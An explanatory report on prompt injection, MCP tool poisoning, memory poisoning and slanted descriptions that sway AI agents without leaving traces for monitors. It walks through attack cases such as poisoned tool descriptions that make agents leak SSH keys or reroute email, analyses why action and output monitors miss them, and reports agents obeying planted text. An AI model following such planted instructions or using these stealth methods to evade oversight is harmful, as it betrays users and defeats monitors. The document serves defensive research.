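# Harmful influence on AI agents that leaves no trace in their actions

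## What does an AI agent read, and what can a monitor see of it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A tool is any function that other software offers to the model, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends email. The model's context is all the text it has when it decides what to do, including some written by strangers. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the descriptions of every available tool, the pages and files the agent has fetched, the results of its earlier calls and, in many products, memories from past conversations.

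Companies that run agents monitor them, often by checking which tools an agent calls and with what arguments, or what it finally tells the user. These checks work when harmful text leads to a harmful action. But text can also influence an agent's choice between legitimate options or bias its summary, and the log of that run then looks like any other.

### One run, step by step

Microsoft (2026) tells a hypothetical story that will serve as an example throughout. A chief financial officer asks an AI assistant to research cloud suppliers for a major investment. The assistant returns a detailed analysis strongly recommending Relecloud (a fictitious company), and the officer's company commits millions to a multi-year contract. Weeks earlier, the officer had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button's link contained an instruction to recommend Relecloud, and the assistant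 stored it in its memory. For a fuller example, suppose also that the assistant can search the web, look up prices, send email and open trial accounts, and that the officer has told it to open one with whichever supplier it picks.

The run begins before the officer types anything. Many agents get their tools from outside servers through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The application that hosts the agent asks each server for its list of tools and loads the entries into the model's context. According to the MCP documentation, each entry has a name and a schema of the tool's parameters, usually a description in ordinary language, and sometimes annotations, such as a hint that the tool is read-only. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)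 lists this registration as the first step of an MCP run, before the user's query. So the description of the price look-up tool is already in the context when the officer's question arrives, and it stays there whether or not the agent ever uses the tool.

Tool descriptions are meant to affect an agent's decisions. For example, the MCP documentation advises the developer of a tool that creates shopping baskets to state in its description how long a basket lasts, so that the model has this information when it decides whether to create one. But whoever runs a server writes its descriptions, and can put a prompt injection in them. This attack, called tool poisoning, can work even if the poisoned tool never runs.

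Next comes the officer's request, and the model writes its first move. This is either a final answer or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool with arguments filled in. The host passes the call to the right server, the server executes it, and the result goes back into the context. Then the model reads everything again and makes its next move. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents resistant to injection, defines the context before turn *j* as the whole record up to that point: the developer's instructions, the list of tools, what the user asked for, and then each action followed by the observation it produced. In symbols, if the agent takes action *a*ⱼ and gets back observation *o*ⱼ, then

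*c*ⱼ₊₁ = *c*ⱼ followed by *a*ⱼ and *o*ⱼ.

Everything the agent reads stays in its context unless the host trims the record. A sentence on the second page it opens is still there twenty calls later, when it compares the suppliers. Memory can keep text for even longer. As Microsoft (2026) pointed out in a June article on guarding AI memory, an attacker has to succeed within a single prompt if the agent has no memory. If it does have memory, the attacker can plant text now and exploit it weeks later, in a conversation where defences are often lower and the text's origin is harder to reconstruct.

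The run ends when the model writes an answer instead of a call. The officer gets a recommendation, and perhaps a trial account.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it, even though the developer meant the CV to be treated as data.

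Older computer systems had a weakness that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the query's structure before adding the user's input, so the database engine cannot read the input as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar fix in telephone networks. A redesign in the 1980s moved the control signals between phone and switch to a separate channel from the voices, so callers could no longer control the switch by whistling into the handset.

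A language model has no separate channel for instructions. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the host uses a template to turn the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with special markers to show which stretch came from the system, the user or a tool. These markers are themselves tokens, and the model processes a planted command in the same way as a genuine one. Developers do rank the sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a system prompt should outrank a user's message, and that the model should treat a tool's output as information and never as a command. But the model has to learn this ranking, since nothing in its construction enforces it. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds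 than by its label. David C doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and advises developers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider may always be able to misdirect.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about which parts of the context come from outside. *RAISED* places only the observations outside the agent's trust boundary, which leaves the tool menu inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) trusts only the system prompt and the user's direct input, and treats stored memory and the outputs of other agents as untrusted, along with web pages. The stricter boundary looks right for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A March 2026 article on the MCP blog warns that a server can declare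 a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

An agent that ignored every instruction that did not come from its user would fail at ordinary tasks. For example, when a web page asks for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox, the agent must follow that instruction to finish the job. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) goes further and disputes the view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. In its example, an email requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The dangerous part is the claim of approval, which may be true or false. Likewise, a comparison site might state falsely that Relecloud holds a security certificate the officer's company requires. The site gives no instruction, but an agent that does its job and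 takes the claim into account chooses the wrong supplier.

It therefore helps to have a notion wider than prompt injection. The influence of a piece of text is the change in the probabilities of an agent's decisions when the text enters the context or leaves it. For a text *t*, a decision *d* and the rest of the context *c*, it is the difference

P(*d* | *c* with *t*) − P(*d* | *c* without *t*).

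Influence is a matter of probabilities because a model usually samples its output, so the same context can lead to different choices on different runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would recommend Relecloud in 30 runs out of 100 without the planted memory and in 70 with it. The memory has a large influence, but the agent might have made any single recommendation of Relecloud without it. The officer's own request rightly influences the agent more than any other text does. Influence is harmful when it shifts the agent's choice towards somebody else's interest without the user's knowledge.

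### What each kind of monitor receives

A monitor is a person or a program that examines some part of a run and judges whether something is wrong. What it can detect depends first on which part it receives. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function from what it receives to a probability for each possible label. The paper's prompt-only monitor receives the prompt, its chain-of-thought monitor receives the prompt and the model's written reasoning, and its output monitor receives the prompt and the final action or answer. Monitors in actual products often receive less than that.

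| Kind of monitor | What it receives | What that is in the supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Action-level monitor | Tool calls with their arguments, sometimes with the user's messages | Searches, price look-ups, emails, the opening of the trial account |
| Output-level monitor | The final text for the user, sometimes with the request | The analysis and the recommendation |
| Reasoning monitor | The reasoning that the model writes out before it acts or answers | Notes on how the suppliers compare |
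| Input monitor | Text on its way into the context | Fetched pages and price lists; tool descriptions and memories only if the developer routes them through the monitor |
| Activation monitor | Numbers from inside the model as it processes each token | The model's internal state while it reads about Relecloud and while it writes |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an action-level monitor in daily use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that checks risky tool calls before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. The developers remove the agent's explanations of its own reasons, so that its arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, because hostile text can enter through them. Google's Chrome browser similarly uses a separate model to approve or veto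 each step that its agent proposes, and that model receives metadata about the step but never the web page (Parker 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

Hiding what an agent reads from a monitor protects the monitor, because a monitor that reads a poisoned page can be fooled just as the agent was. But the monitor then cannot see why the agent acted. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that if the agent names a particular job that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up.

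Both companies therefore check incoming text as well. Anthropic scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs before they enter the context, and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Chrome runs a classifier on every page the agent sees, although Parker concedes it "cannot flag everything that might influence the model".

An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to research on what information can be decoded from a model's internal states. A probe requires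 access to those states, which the company that serves the model has but an ordinary customer does not.

A monitor's view also depends on what is recorded. The MCP documentation says client software should log tool usage for audit. David C suggests a much fuller log, potentially including the model's complete input and output. With that complete record, an investigator can at least look back at what the agent read.

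### Four cases

Harmful text can show itself in the record of a run to very different degrees. The supplier example gives four cases.

1. **An open foreign action.** A page about cloud prices contains a planted instruction to email the company's requirements to an outside address. The agent sends the email and mentions it in its answer. The log holds a call that nobody asked for, and the officer can read about it.

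2. **An unreported foreign action.** The agent sends the same email, but its answer contains only the comparison of suppliers. An output-level monitor now has nothing to object to. An action-level monitor still has the email, its recipient and its contents.

3. **An ordinary action with a hidden cause.** The agent searches, looks up prices and opens a trial account with Relecloud. The officer authorised every one of these steps. What settled the choice was the line in memory, or a sentence in the description of a tool that the agent never called, and neither appears among the calls.

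4. **A changed judgement or an omission.** Here the officer wants only a report, and the agent makes exactly the calls that it would have made otherwise. The planted text alters the report: Relecloud moves to the top, or a record of outages at its data centres goes unmentioned.

Foreign actions are the natural target of action-level monitoring. Anthropic defends its classifier's limited input with the example of an agent that reads a file and then posts secret credentials to an external address. The classifier never sees the file and doesn't need to, because the user would not want the credentials posted, whatever prompted it. This defense doesn't work for the trial account, because the call to open an account with Relecloud is the same whether Relecloud won on its merits, which is fine, or planted text decided the matter, which is a harm. Narisetty and colleagues note the same limit for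 any layer that handles only tool inputs and outputs. Such a layer cannot observe how the model's hidden reasoning turned untrusted text into an argument for a call.

A change in an agent's judgement does not itself produce a tool call for a monitor to examine. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a slanted paragraph is none of these. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading summaries among the harms that controlling an agent's actions does not address, and they expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write. A text-to-text attack is one whose only effect is on what the agent writes.

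The ordinary action with a hidden cause and the changed judgement are the core of the subject. In both, the influence may leave no trace. A trace is anything in the record available to a monitor that differs from what an uninfluenced run could have produced, so whether an influence leaves one depends on what the monitor can see. In the Relecloud story, an uninfluenced assistant could have made the same calls, and an honest analysis might have reached the same recommendation. However, the assistant's list of saved memories contains the planted line in plain words, and the officer could open the settings and read it. Even then the officer would know only that the line was there. To know whether it decided the choice of supplier, the officer would also need to know what the assistant would have recommended without it.

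## How can a tool that is never called change what an agent does?

In April 2025 two security companies showed that the description of one tool can change how an agent uses another. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named the attack "tool poisoning" in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and tried it on Cursor, a popular programming agent.

In their first experiment, the agent, Cursor, still called the poisoned tool. The tool came from an outside server and added two numbers, but its description included instructions to first read some private files and pass their contents along in a spare parameter. Cursor read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and a configuration file of a kind that typically holds passwords for other services, and sent both to the server. Cursor had asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the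 whole input, so the user could not see the key.

In the second experiment, the user's task did not require the poisoned tool. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sends email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. This time the tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. When the user asked for an email to be sent, Cursor sent it to the attacker, even if the user had named a different recipient.

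Invariant Labs points out that the changed address appears in the log only in the arguments of the email call. The post also describes a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs argues that a server that combined the two attacks could take over an agent without appearing in the log that the user sees, because that log would list only trusted tools.

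Three weeks later, another security company, Trail of Bits, published a similar result, which it called "line jumping". In *Jumping the line* (2025), a tool's description contained the false statement that the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix actually opened the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. The applications and models the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands when they used other tools.

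Trail of Bits argues that this breaks two promises of MCP. The first is that a tool can do harm only when the agent calls it, which requires the user's consent. But the tool's description is in the context before there is any call to approve. The second is that servers are isolated, so a malicious one cannot interfere with a trusted one. But the malicious server needs no connection to the trusted server, because the model can follow the malicious server's instructions when it uses the trusted server's tools. Human approval of each command is also a weak safeguard. Many programming agents let users turn it off, and people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so they are badly placed to spot a harmful addition.

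The company also lists consequences that it did not test. In one, a tool's description makes an assistant leave certain security warnings out of what it tells an engineer. The assistant could still make the same tool calls it would have made without the description.

### How a description reaches decisions about other tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write an agent's choice as a draw from a probability distribution. Slightly simplified, it is

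*a*ₜ ~ π(*m*ₜ, *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ).

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's action at step *t*, either a message or a tool call with its arguments. The model is π, *m*ₜ is its record of the run so far, and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the descriptions of all *n* tools. The model has to compare the tools to pick one, so it gets every description at once, and nothing stops *d*₁ from affecting decisions about other tools. In an ordinary program, a function that never runs has no effect, and neither does its documentation, but an agent's tool descriptions are part of the input to every decision.

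The attacker replaces some of the tool descriptions without changing what the tools do. The attack succeeds if an action the attacker wants appears in the run when it otherwise would not have. This is the influence of a text, as defined earlier, except that the comparison should be with a harmless description of the same tool, because removing the description would also remove the tool.

It is sometimes desirable for one tool's description to affect how an agent uses another. For example, the description of a bank-transfer tool may include an instruction to verify the user's identity with a different tool first. A filter that rejected every description mentioning another tool would block such instructions. Shi and colleagues add that it would miss descriptions that steer the agent without naming any tool.

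An agent sees a poisoned tool description from the start, whereas a poisoned web page affects it only if it opens the page. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much timing matters, using a protocol that lets websites offer tools to agents. A malicious description succeeded in 82% of runs when the agent received it before any sensitive material, in 62% when it came after that material, and in 28% when it came just before the agent's final action. The agent did call the malicious tool in these tests, but timing may well have a similar effect when the tool is never called.

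However, an agent can also easily overlook a tool's description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took planted instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in the results that tools return, and moved them into tool descriptions, where they almost entirely stopped working. On Qwen3-8b, a small open model, they succeeded in 0.1% of cases with the model's reasoning mode on and 0.0% with it off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for instructions written specifically for descriptions. The researchers hypothesize that a tool's result is the newest text in the context and looks like the next thing to deal with, whereas a description is one entry in a long list. An instruction in a description therefore has to work as a standing rule that applies whenever a certain kind of task comes up, like the false rule about email in the Cursor experiment.

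There is usually no check between the server and the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) inspected the code of twelve frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. They then ran the same attacks through all twelve. In nine, between 23% and 26% of attacks succeeded, a spread no larger than chance would produce (*p* = 0.91). Attacks succeeded less often in two others because of features that were not intended as defences. Pydantic AI, for example, rejects tools with duplicate names, which lowered the success rate to 16.6%. Apart from such accidental protection, whether a poisoned description works depends on the model.

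### Two patterns, and what the log shows of each

*MINDGUARD* (Wang et al.) distinguishes two ways a poisoned tool description can change a call. Suppose the user's request requires tool *T* with arguments *A*, but the agent instead calls *T*′ with arguments *A*′. In both cases, *T*′ is a legitimate tool on a trusted server.

- In an **unrelated call**, *T*′ ≠ *T*. The user asks for a new directory, and the agent reads the user's SSH key, because the description of some other tool presents this as a required step.
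- In a **call with altered arguments**, *T*′ = *T* but *A*′ ≠ *A*. The user asks for an email, and the agent sends it to the wrong address.

When the planted text leads the agent to make an unrelated call, the log contains an action that nobody asked for. A monitor with access to the user's request can flag it, and reading an SSH key to create a directory should look odd. But the log doesn't show what prompted the call, since the poisoned tool isn't in it. Many unrequested calls are also innocent, because agents often open files to work out how to do a task. If the planted text targets a file less obviously sensitive than a key, the call may pass as ordinary preparation.

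When a call's arguments are altered, the log still contains a call to the expected tool, so a monitor that receives only tool names cannot detect the change. A monitor that receives the arguments and the user's messages can compare the address in the call with the one the user gave, if there was one. If the user wrote "send this to our accountant", the agent had to look up the address, and the monitor would have to repeat the look-up to know that the result was wrong.

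In both patterns, the log contains the harmful call but not the reason for it. The abstract of *MINDGUARD* states that poisoned tools leave "no behavioral trace to monitor", which is true of the poisoned tool itself but too strong as a claim about the attack. Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues say more carefully that one cannot tell from a record of calls whether a call came from a correct reading of the user's wishes or from planted text. Their detector therefore examines the model's internal attention instead.

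Both patterns assume that the user's request determines the right tool and arguments, but often it doesn't. In the supplier example, the officer let the agent choose the supplier for the trial account. Suppose the agent also has a currency converter, which it never calls, and the converter's description includes the false claim that the company's accounts department can pay only Relecloud's invoices. If the agent then opens the account with Relecloud, there is no correct *A* to compare with *A*′. The experiments on tool poisoning mostly leave this case out, probably because benchmark makers need outcomes they can score as wrong.

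### How often it works

The main evidence on uncalled tools comes from MCPTox, which collected 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools from eight fields of application. Each test added one poisoned tool to a server's list, put the whole list into the model's system prompt and gave the model an ordinary request. MCPTox then recorded which tool the model tried to call and with what arguments. Language models drafted the cases, and the researchers checked by hand that a trusted tool on the server could carry out the malicious act.

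The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,497 cases, although its abstract gives 1,348. In all of them the attacker wants a trusted tool to do the harm while the poisoned tool never runs. They differ in how the attack starts:

- In 224 cases the user asks for what the poisoned tool pretends to offer, such as the time of day. The description sends the agent to a different tool to do something harmful.
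- In 548 cases the poisoned tool poses as a background process, such as a security check, and the user asks for something else. The agent is supposed to make an unrelated call.
- In 725 cases the description changes the arguments of a call that the user did want.

The attacks with altered arguments worked best, and they also show less in the log. They succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.7% for the unrelated calls prompted by a background tool. With OpenAI's o1-mini, in the plainest version of the test, the rates were 90.2% and 56.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that altered arguments work better because the call as a whole still fits what the user wanted, so the model has less to notice.

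Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model carried on as if the planted text were not there.

In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reported results for only the 548 background-tool cases, as a baseline for their own attack. The table gives these baseline results as percentages of valid responses. The small remainder in each row is calls to other tools and refusals.

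| Model | Reasoning mode | Attack succeeded | Model called the poisoned tool itself | Model ignored the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | on | 66.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| o1-mini | on | 59.5 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 54.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 46.0 | 11.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-32b | on | 45.1 | 7.7 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 44.8 | 16.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-235b | on | 32.5 | 7.7 | 59.5 |
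| Qwen3-8b | on | 20.3 | 8.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-32b | off | 9.5 | 19.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-235b | off | 8.0 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8b | off | 4.3 | 15.3 | 80.4 |

The table omits GPT-3.5-turbo, on which the two papers disagree. Li and colleagues give it a baseline of 48.2%, while MCPTox reports between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack. The papers agree fairly well on the other models. Li and colleagues also developed an attack that tunes the descriptions automatically. The tuned descriptions succeeded more often than these hand-made ones, and one of the two scanners the team tried seldom flagged the tuned versions.

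The success rates understate how often the planted text had an effect. MCPTox counts a call to the poisoned tool as a failed attack because it is not stealthy. With reasoning off, attacks on Qwen3-235b succeeded in only 8.0% of cases, but the model called the poisoned tool in another 43.6%. It might have made some of those calls with a harmless description too, but the poisoned description may have influenced it in about half of all cases, more often than with reasoning on.

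The rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o-mini fell for 54.0% of the attacks in the table. The same model took the attacker's action in only 10.3% of cases when Shi and colleagues poisoned the descriptions of rarely used tools in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for banking, travel and office tasks. The rate rose to 19.6% when they poisoned frequently used tools instead. In these tests, the agent had to work through a whole task, and the attacker wanted conspicuous actions such as a money transfer. Agents running on the larger GPT-4o still finished most of their tasks under attack, so a completed task doesn't show that the agent was unaffected.

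### Why reasoning modes were often more vulnerable

Qwen3 models were easier to fool in MCPTox when they reasoned before acting. Users can switch the models' reasoning on and off, which allows a direct comparison. Across all three types of attack, turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8b version, from 5.1% to 27.1% for 14b, from 23.7% to 58.5% for 32b and from 17.2% to 50.6% for 235b.

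Wang and colleagues attribute this to ability, arguing that more capable models are better at following instructions, including planted ones. This may explain differences between models, but it explains less about a single model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Its training is the same in both modes, so something about the act of reasoning must matter.

An experiment on a different attack suggests that a tool's description has more effect when the agent's reasoning mentions what the description tells it to look for. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a 20-round task and a malicious tool whose description told them to call it when a certain corrupted piece of text appeared. The attack weakened as the run went on, and for most models its lowest success rate in any round was close to zero. It failed on the small model Qwen-2.5-7B even at the start. The researchers then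 wrote the first few words of the agent's reasoning themselves, so that it began by remarking on the corrupted text. Qwen-2.5-7B then called the malicious tool about 90% of the time or more in every round.

The description had been in the context all along, but the model had lacked a step connecting the present situation to the rule in that description. Written reasoning tends to supply such steps. A model that answers at once picks the obvious tool, while one that first goes over its task, its tools and their conditions is more likely to notice the planted rule, and it complies if it takes the rule for a genuine one. The agents in this experiment did call the poisoned tool, so applying this explanation to uncalled tools is an inference, but the Qwen3 rows of the table fit it. All three versions called the poisoned tool itself more often with reasoning off than with it on. They seem to have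 registered that the description presented the tool as important without working out that it directed them elsewhere.

Reasoning can also work against an attacker. MCPTox repeated its tests with an emphatic marker of urgency in front of the planted instructions, which raised the attacks' success by 2.0 percentage points on average. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested with reasoning on, success fell from 42.2% to 9.3% on the unrelated calls prompted by a background tool, and from 47.7% to 6.4% on altered arguments. The marker most likely gave the manipulation away. Reasoning makes a model more likely to take a tool's description into account, so its effect on an attack depends on whether the model believes the description.

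### Models of 2026

All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and the best models have since become much more resistant to tool poisoning in general. Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios, 26 of them through tool descriptions, against 18 models. They executed the tools, which MCPTox did not, and used a decoy server to record whether any secrets arrived. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate ranged from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8 of 530 tests, and in 223 the model explicitly refused, citing the poisoned description. Models almost never refused this way in 2025, and the old finding that more capable models are easier to poison doesn't hold for these two Claude models.

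However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes made the harmful call even after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

We can't assume these rates hold for tools that the agent never calls. In 64.9% of the successes that Shaikh and Montaruli counted, the evidence was a call to the attacker's own tool. Lee and colleagues found that poisoned descriptions succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6, but success meant calling the malicious tool. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73.9% for Grok 4.3 for attacks through servers and tools, but that category combines poisoned descriptions with poisoned results and with server misbehaviour that the model never sees.

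Nobody appears to have published how often attacks through uncalled tools succeed on any model released in 2026. The *MCPTox* page in Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI evaluations, links to a version of the benchmark that anyone can run on newer models, but it gives no results. This gap matters because an instruction to call an unfamiliar tool is the most conspicuous kind a poisoned description can contain, and a model may have learned to refuse it without becoming any less likely to follow an instruction to change the address in an email it was already going to send.

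Companies differ on how seriously to take the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, all of which were rejected. But on 30 June 2026 Microsoft published guidance warning that poisoned tool descriptions can make agents leak sensitive data through approved tool calls, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026).

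## How can a document sway a choice when the agent does only what it was asked?

Attackers who use tool poisoning usually want the agent to do something the user would reject on sight, such as emailing a stranger. But many tasks, like the officer's choice of a supplier, have no single right answer. The same is true when an agent picks headphones, a source to cite or one of two search tools. An outsider can profit from such a task by making one legitimate option look better than the others, without making the agent misbehave.

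An outsider can sway the agent's choice in three ways: by hiding an instruction in a page the agent reads, by presenting an option in a slanted way without giving any instruction, or by planting a line in the agent's memory that takes effect weeks later. Researchers have counted hidden instructions and planted memories in real web pages and emails, but the best measurements of how far text can shift a choice come from experiments with slanted presentation.

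### Instructions hidden in web pages

To find out how common hidden instructions are, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added matches from two services that scan internet-connected servers, then removed harmless ones, such as tutorials about prompt injection. This left 15,387 genuine cases, about 87% of them invisible to a human visitor.

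Most of these were not meant to sway a choice. The largest group was 8,894 attempts to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce garbage, and 4,093 were attempts to stop them from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Only 1,521 were attempts to manipulate a reputation, for example by telling the model to promote a product, cite a page as authoritative or favour a job candidate.

Even that number overstates how many people are trying this. The 1,521 cases came from 139 sites, and 542 of them, all demands for citation, came from just two. But the search could find only the phrases on its list. Some 99% of the cases it found included an explicit instruction for the model to drop its current task, and the search would have missed a page that promoted a product more politely.

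Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the prompts by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Small models followed the hidden text in 8.0% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for pages with their HTML markup and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Markup can reveal that a passage is invisible to human readers, which may make a model less likely to follow it. But raw responses are very long, and a quarter of those runs ended in an error, so the 0.2% doesn't show that the models resisted the prompts.

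These rates are weak evidence of how an agent would choose a supplier. The 100 prompts had many different purposes, and the models had no decision to make. The researchers also looked for outputs in which a model followed the planted instruction instead of summarising, so they could have missed a summary that merely became more favourable to one product.

### Self-praise in a tool's description

A choice between two tools is easier to study, because an experimenter can make the tools identical. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 tasks from a public test of tool use, each with the one tool it needed. They added a copy of that tool with an edited description and recorded which of the two the model used. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%.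 The researchers ran every task with the tools in both orders to cancel out this bias.

Adding one sentence to praise the tool as the best for its purpose and ask the model to prefer it raised the edited copy's use to more than seven times that of the original. For this and other edits, the table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original.

| What the added text did | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
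|---|---|---|
| Praised the tool and asked for priority | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Praised the tool only | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Asked for priority only | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Said that someone actively maintains the tool | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Gave an example of its use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Named a famous company as its developer | 1.29 to 1.44 | 0.96 to 1.01 |
| Claimed a large number of users | 1.25 to 1.29 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

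Praise alone worked better than a request for priority alone, so a filter that looks for instructions would catch the request but miss the more effective praise. The outcome of the task doesn't reveal the influence either. GPT-4.1 solved 78.9% of the tasks correctly with the full sentence in place, compared with 81.0% when the two descriptions were identical. The log records a call to a suitable tool with the right arguments.

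The effect also appeared across ten models and a larger set of tasks. The models correctly used tools with this kind of self-praise in 81.8% of cases and their plain rivals in 7.3%. The advantage disappeared when the rival's description combined several edits, including self-praise, so even an honest developer has a reason to add self-praise to keep up with competitors.

Users lost nothing in this experiment, because both tools did the same job. In practice, the tool with the boastful description might cost more, work less well or keep the user's data.

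### What a sales pitch is worth to a shopping agent

Shopping experiments can show how much worse off a slant can leave the user, which tests with identical tools cannot. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop visited by agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four, and had to buy one for a customer with no particular requirements. The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure how each affected the choice.

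If an agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, a badge naming it the shop's "overall pick" raised this to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%, so the agents seem to discount labelled advertising. Claude Sonnet 4 also bought a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner, and an instruction to ignore position made little difference.

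To put a price on the badge, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model of choice. Each product *j* has a score *U*ⱼ, the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys it is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. The badge adds an amount *b* to the score. Multiplying the price by *r* subtracts *p* ln *r*, where *p* is the agent's sensitivity to price. The two effects cancel when *r* = exp(*b*/*p*). For Claude Sonnet 4, *b* was 1.060 and *p* was 1.623, which makes *r* about 1.92. In other words, the badge made up for a price 92% higher.

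Shops award such badges, but sellers write their own descriptions. In another experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, having been told not to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. The new text had no statistically significant effect in three quarters of the cases, but in one case it added 23.6 points.

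Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of a single sentence more directly. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sales sentence to one of them, and then raised that product's price. The sentence's price equivalent is the smallest increase, as a fraction of the rival's price, at which the model chose the product with the sentence no more than half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines, and balanced the order of the two products throughout.

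They found that the share of choices is a poor guide to how strong an influence is. In six of their test conditions, the agent chose the product with the sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The six sentences looked equally powerful, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest sentence offset a premium of less than $2, and the strongest offset about $21. The sevenfold preference that Faghih and colleagues found is also a poor guide to strength, because a slight preference can decide almost every choice between identical tools.

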